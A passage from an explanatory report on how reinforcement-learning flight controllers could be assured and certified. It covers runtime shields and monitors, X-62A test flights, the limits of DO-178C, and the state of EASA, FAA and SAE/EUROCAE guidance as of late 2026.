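| Strong stress | 60% | 75% | 95% |

Both shields slowed the response to an ordinary change of target speed. The policy settled in 2.3 seconds alone, 4.7 seconds with the simple shield and 6.3 seconds with the statistical one.

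The improvement over the policy alone is probably real. The difference between the shields is less certain, because two equally good shields would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 9% of the time. One failure in 20 flights is consistent with a true failure rate above 20%.

The shield's guarantee is probabilistic because its error allowance comes from conformal prediction, the method behind Patel and colleagues' uncertainty sets. The allowance covers 70% of the errors on a set of calibration flights, so on similar flights it should cover the error in a one-step prediction at least 70% of the time. If errors at different steps were independent, it would cover all six predictions in a row only 12% of the time. To be 95% sure that the allowance covers every one-step error in a 600-step flight, a designer might need 99.992% confidence at each step, which would take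 about 12,000 independent calibration samples.

The calibration flights also all took place under nominal conditions, so the 70% guarantee doesn't explain the 95% success rate under strong stress, which is an experimental result. A designer can enlarge the allowance to cover a limited change in conditions, but only if they know how large the change could be. The requirement also concerns accurate speed control, so meeting it doesn't ensure that the aircraft is safe.

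### Learned agents on combat aircraft

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. According to The Air Current, its "safety trips" date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot, who can also disconnect the controller at any time.

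Learned agents flew the X-62A 12 times in December 2022, fighting simulated opponents. AFRL says the safety trips let engineers update an agent and fly it again within hours. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that there were no major problems, but that the agents behaved somewhat differently than in simulation.

DARPA's programme had made 21 flights by September 2023, including dogfights with a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other. The safety pilots never had to take over, but officials declined to tell Defense News (*US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet*, 2024) how often the AI had won.

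Even if all 21 flights had used the same agent, this record would be consistent with a pilot having to take over on 13% of flights. But the team tested several agents and changed more than 100,000 lines of software during testing. The flights are good evidence that the safeguards let engineers test unproven agents quickly, but weak evidence that any one agent was robust. Because every flight used the same airframe, they also can't show how an agent would cope with differences between aircraft.

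In later, more demanding tests, reported in February 2026, an agent trained to evade missiles manoeuvred the X-62A at the limits of its flight envelope (The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA*). Engineers also tested software that measures how closely an agent's real flying matches its simulated flying. Such software could eventually warn a monitor that the simulator is wrong before the aircraft reaches a limit.

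In April 2026, AI agents using live infrared data made 27 interceptions over eight flights, as D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*. A parallel programme tested improved rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

Learned agents also fly a standard F-16 and a Gripen E. DARPA's programme manager said in July 2026 that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of AI in combat. These flights show increasing capability, but none of the published results gives a failure rate over a stated uncertainty set.

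### False alarms and unstable switching

A boundary that covers the worst aircraft is too cautious for the others. In the pull-up example, an ordinary aircraft could wait until 87.5 metres if the learned controller behaved well, but the monitor has to act at 127 metres. If the monitor intervenes needlessly once every ten hours and prevents a real accident once every 1,000 hours, 99% of its interventions are false alarms. Each false alarm interrupts the flight and adds the risk of an unnecessary manoeuvre.

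Switching can also upset the aircraft. If the learned controller is holding the elevator up and the backup immediately commands it down, the movement may cause the kind of disturbance the backup is supposed to prevent. ASTM requires designers to avoid this and to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

Repeated switching between controllers is also dangerous. Fisac and colleagues' drone switched back and forth near the edge of its safe set, which slowed learning. Two controllers that are each stable can be unstable when they alternate. Suppose one turns a pitch error $p$ and pitch rate $q$ into $(2q, 0)$ at the next step, and the other turns them into $(0, 2p)$. Either controller on its own removes any error within two steps, but if they alternate, an error can quadruple every two steps. Making the backup stay in control for a minimum time prevents this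 but reduces performance.

### When there is no time to recover

In the elevator example, suppose the monitor sees only the pitch error, and the learned controller might push the elevator fully the wrong way until the backup takes over. With the weakest elevator, the largest error at which the monitor can safely wait depends on how long the takeover takes:

| Steps before the backup takes over | Largest safe error |
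|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.39 |
| 4 | None |

With a four-step delay, or 0.08 seconds at 50 steps a second, the learned controller could make the aircraft unrecoverable even from an error of zero. The same happens in any system of this form if an uncontrolled error doubles during the delay. If the error grew by only 2% per step, it would take 0.7 seconds to double, and a monitor that reacted in 0.1 seconds could intervene as late as 81% of the recoverable limit.

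If the learned controller could move the elevator through only a fifth of its range, the monitor could wait until the error reached about 0.95 before intervening, even with the four-step delay. A filter that checks every command before it reaches the elevator avoids the delay, but it needs a model accurate enough to identify unsafe commands in time. For a very unstable aircraft, it may be safer to keep a conventional inner loop and use the learned controller for guidance or small corrections, even if a single network would fly better on average.

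## What do aviation regulators require of a learned controller?

If no backup could take over in time, the learned controller itself has to meet the airworthiness rules. As of December 2026, there is no finished standard for showing that a controller trained by reinforcement learning meets them. EASA's guidance on reinforcement learning is still a draft. So is the main industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, which leaves reinforcement learning to a second edition. The older safety rules still apply, including the limits on how probable failures of each severity can be and the ban on single failures with catastrophic effects.

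### Why existing software assurance fits badly

Manufacturers normally show that aircraft software is acceptable by following DO-178C, a standard that the US organisation RTCA published in 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes it as ED-12C. The process has four main steps:

1. Engineers write high-level requirements for what the software must do.
2. They refine these into low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information.
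3. Programmers write the code, and the team links each part of it to the requirement it implements.
4. The team tests the software against the requirements and measures how much of the code the tests exercised.

The links work in both directions, so engineers can use them to find requirements that have no code and code that has no requirement and may do something nobody asked for. The measurement in the last step becomes stricter with the assurance level. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's result by itself.

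A neural network breaks this chain at the second step. In *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the SAE International and EUROCAE committee writing the new standard explains that the machine develops the low-level design, which engineers can't trace directly to what the aircraft needs. Each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, for example, has about 13,000 weights. A programmer could write the code that runs the networks in a few dozen lines, each with a clear purpose. But the weights determine which way the aircraft turns, and no individual weight corresponds to a requirement.

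Measuring how much of the code the tests run doesn't help either. In the two-neuron network from the elevator example, each neuron outputs its input or zero, whichever is larger, and the weights give a gain of 0.96. If both neurons share the code that makes this choice, a single test at $x = 1$ runs every line and takes both branches. Raising the gain to 1.2 doesn't change the code, so the same test still gives full coverage. But if the elevator is twice as strong as modelled, the network with a gain of 0.96 removes the pitch error, while the one with a gain of 1.2 makes it diverge. The network with the higher gain would even score better in a tracking test on the modelled aircraft.

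DO-178C is still useful for showing that the code that runs the network does the arithmetic correctly. Conventional control laws also contain numbers that no requirement specifies individually, such as gains tuned for each speed and altitude. Engineers can accept those because there are few enough to understand and check during clearance.

Requirements are easier to write for flight control than for computer vision. Engineers already have precise requirements for an aircraft's pitch response, such as stability margins and handling-quality levels, whereas nobody can write a complete requirement for what a runway looks like to a camera. Engineers can test a learned controller as a whole against the pitch requirements, even though they can't trace those requirements to its weights.

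### EASA's first rule proposal

EASA intends to replace the missing link with what it calls learning assurance, which *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) describes as the equivalent of development assurance for traditional software. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says it wants evidence that the system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". This evidence includes robustness tests, controls on the quality of the training data, monitoring in service and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment.

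EASA took its first step towards making this binding on November 10, 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, which also amended the EU's basic aviation law. It covers supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples labelled with the right answer, and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA will extend the framework to reinforcement learning later.

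Public comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA does not appear to have published it by early December.

The proposal also limits what an approved system may do. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it would initially restrict how critical an AI system may be, and that certified systems would not be allowed to learn during operation. Developers would retrain them on the ground and introduce each update through a documented process. The ban on learning during operation would rule out a controller like the one on the Cessna Citation, which learned to fly the aircraft in the air.

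Raguse and colleagues' design is harder to classify because its network is frozen before take-off but adjusts twelve estimates of the aircraft's behaviour during flight. Conventional adaptive controllers do much the same without a neural network. A regulator that bans learning in operation therefore needs to distinguish between changing the policy and letting a fixed policy change its estimates.

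### Who is in charge of an inner loop?

EASA grades AI systems by how much they do without a person, in addition to the severity of a failure:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Helps a person understand a situation or decide what to do |
| 2 | Makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

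NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2, and a learned inner loop doesn't clearly fit either. It moves the elevator automatically, so it does more than assist the pilot, as Level 1 describes. On a naturally stable aircraft, the pilot can disconnect the loop and fly by hand, which might count as the oversight that Level 2 requires. On an aircraft too unstable to fly by hand, disconnecting it would cause a crash, so the pilot would have no real oversight. Level 3 would be a more accurate description, although the pilot still chooses where to go.

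The classification could affect how soon a developer can get approval. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA doesn't expect any Level 2 system to gain approval before 2035. He gave the same date for Level 3 systems that a person can override, and 2050 for Level 3 systems that nobody can override. These dates are Mitchell's account of EASA's expectations, and he was advising flight schools rather than aircraft designers.

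### The draft guidance on reinforcement learning

EASA develops its ideas in concept papers before it writes rules. Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 and forms the basis of the terms of reference for the current rulemaking. Its aircraft examples include a camera system that guides landings, a system that suggests radio frequencies, and automatic taxiing, but no inner flight-control loop.

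EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments until August 12. It adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems. In December, EASA's consultation page still had only the proposed version. The final version will also be guidance, so EASA would have to amend its rules to make any of it binding.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post on the draft's opening chapters, describes the general approach. EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system, and aims to keep the uncertainty within known bounds. Developers declare the conditions that the system can handle, called its operational design domain, and show that it works there. Engineers who can't trace an output to a requirement can then at least show that it occurred inside the declared boundaries.

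The operational design domain is close to what control engineers call an uncertainty set only if it includes the aircraft as well as the network's inputs. Suppose a developer declares that the two-neuron network handles pitch errors from −1 to 1, but doesn't mention the elevator. With weights of 1.2 and an elevator twice as strong as modelled, an error of 0.1 grows by 20% per step and stays inside the declared range for twelve steps. At 50 steps a second, a monitor that checked only that range would raise no alarm for about a quarter of a second, although the loop was unstable from the start. The domain therefore has to list ranges for mass, centre of gravity, delay and control effectiveness, including errors that no sensor measures directly.

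### Simulators, rewards and representative data

Assurance methods written for supervised learning don't carry over directly to reinforcement learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts one such method, AMLAS, to build safety arguments for systems trained this way. It demonstrates the adapted method on a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without a collision.

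An auditor of a reinforcement learning controller has to examine the simulator, the reward and the range of simulated conditions, because there is no fixed set of labelled examples to check as there is in supervised learning. The simulator produces the examples, and the reward takes the place of the labels. The policy also influences which examples it sees, because its commands determine where the aircraft goes next.

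EASA told Halldale that developers will have to keep their data sets independent and ensure that training and test data accurately represent operating conditions. Independence is difficult when the same simulator generates both sets. Randomizing the gusts produces new test flights, but if the simulator overstates the elevator's effectiveness, the same error appears in training and testing. Only real flights, or a simulator built from different data, could reveal it.

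Representative training data can also make a controller less safe. In the elevator example, training with a bell curve centred on the modelled strength produced a gain that leads to divergence at the upper limit, while training with a uniform distribution produced a stable one. If the bell curve accurately described the fleet, the more representative training data would produce the more dangerous controller. A sensible rule would therefore require representative data in the tests, add test runs at the limits of each condition, and let developers overrepresent extreme conditions in training.

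### What did MLEAP find?

EASA commissioned a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways of meeting its objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. According to EASA, the project studied whether data sets are complete and representative, whether a model's performance generalises to new data, and whether the model is robust and stable. The three organisations tried methods on speech recognition for air traffic control, image-based maintenance inspection, and the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system.

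The final report, from May 2024, recommends a general development process and methods for each topic. They help a developer decide what evidence to collect, but they don't guarantee a new controller's performance.

A generalisation guarantee limits how much worse a model can do on new cases than on the cases used to build or test it. Pick-to-Learn provides one. Like most such guarantees, it assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, so it doesn't cover an airframe heavier than any in the data.

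Robustness also has two meanings. Machine learning researchers often call a network robust if a small change in its inputs causes only a small change in its output. Control engineers call a controller robust if the closed loop stays stable when the aircraft differs from the model, which testing the network by itself can't establish. The two-neuron network with weights of 1.2 meets the first definition, since a change in the pitch error changes the command by at most 1.2 times as much, but it still loses control of the aircraft when the elevator is too strong.

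*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that how to achieve EASA's objectives is still an open question, because EASA doesn't specify the tools or processes. Developers of flight controls can therefore use established methods such as structured singular value analysis, but it is hard to know in advance how much evidence will be enough.

### The joint industry standard

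SAE International, a US-based engineering standards body, and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to fill the gap left by DO-178C. Its first publication, released in the US as SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), set out what a new standard would need. The standard will appear as ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe.

As of the August 2025 draft, the first edition of the SAE International and EUROCAE standard covers only networks trained by supervised learning and frozen before use. It also stops at assurance level C, so developers can't use it for a function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. The two organizations describe these limits as a deliberate precaution because the technology is new. The existing standards for systems, software and hardware still apply alongside it.

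A developer might try to fit a reinforcement learning policy into this scope by using supervised learning to train a second network to copy it. The frozen copy would technically qualify, but its labels would only be the first policy's commands, so if the first policy diverges with a strong elevator, a perfect copy would too.

The first edition is late. The committee received about 1,800 comments in the first SAE ballot and in August 2025 was aiming to publish in June 2026. These are the dates now listed on EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, along with the status of EASA's drafts:

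| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules, comments closed | To be added later |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance, comments closed | Included |
| ARP6983/ED-324, first edition | Draft, due December 31, 2026 | Excluded |
| Report on gaps in ARP6983/ED-324 for reinforcement learning | Draft, due June 30, 2027 | Its main subject |

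The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in the second edition. The gap report is due six months after the first edition, so the second edition is unlikely to appear before the second half of 2027.

### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA's roadmap for AI safety assurance, published in 2024, is a plan for developing methods of approval and doesn't give applicants specific tests to pass. The FAA intends to start with low-risk uses and learn from them. It also intends to rely on industry standards where it can, so the delay to ARP6983 matters in the US too.

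The FAA's roadmap treats learning AI, which keeps changing in operation, as a separate problem from learned AI, which is fixed before deployment. EASA's current proposal excludes learning AI from certified use. Neither approach makes a controller robust, because a fixed policy can still diverge on an aircraft that differs from the model it was trained on.

### A process, a probability or a worst case?

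As EASA and the joint committee describe them, the new AI documents mainly require developers to follow a process in which they define the function and its operating conditions, control the data, train and test the system, and monitor it in service. Developers must also set performance targets and connect them to the safety assessment. Neither body describes a general requirement to prove a minimum level of performance for every plausible aircraft.

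The older aircraft rules set the probabilities and worst-case limits, and they apply whatever technology the controller uses. A learned controller whose failure could be catastrophic must still meet the limit of one failure in a billion flight hours. A learned automatic landing system must also stay within its risk limits when one condition is at its most adverse value. EASA says that using AI "cannot lower safety expectations", so the new process adds to these requirements.

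According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 includes one idea based on average safety. EASA could lower an AI system's required assurance level by one if the system makes operations demonstrably safer overall, except for the most catastrophic failures. This exception seems reasonable, because fewer minor accidents can justify somewhat less assurance work for a moderately critical system, but a good average shouldn't excuse weak evidence that a system won't cause the loss of the aircraft.

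A process requirement suits failures that nobody can count, but even perfect compliance doesn't show that a controller is stable on the worst-case aircraft. Clearance provides that evidence for conventional control laws. Developers of a learned controller would also have to provide it, using closed-loop analysis where it works and simulation over the full range of aircraft elsewhere.

### The route to certification today

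A manufacturer can seek certification before the new rules are in place, because EASA and the FAA can write special conditions for a particular product when existing rules don't cover a novel feature. EASA said in its 2023 AI roadmap that it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. The requirements for the first learned flight controller could therefore come from negotiations between one manufacturer and its regulator.

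Flights on research aircraft set little precedent for certifying a learned controller for service. The Citation and X-62A tests needed permission to experiment, which can be based on safety pilots, a restricted flight envelope and other precautions. Certification would let ordinary crews use the controller on passenger flights, for years, on every aircraft of the type.

The easiest learned controller to certify would probably be a frozen policy with limited authority, such as a guidance function or a small correction to a conventional control law, on an aircraft that stays safe when the policy is switched off. The manufacturer could then apply the strictest assurance to the monitor and backup. A learned inner loop on an unstable aircraft would need level A assurance, and there is no finished standard for reinforcement learning at any level.
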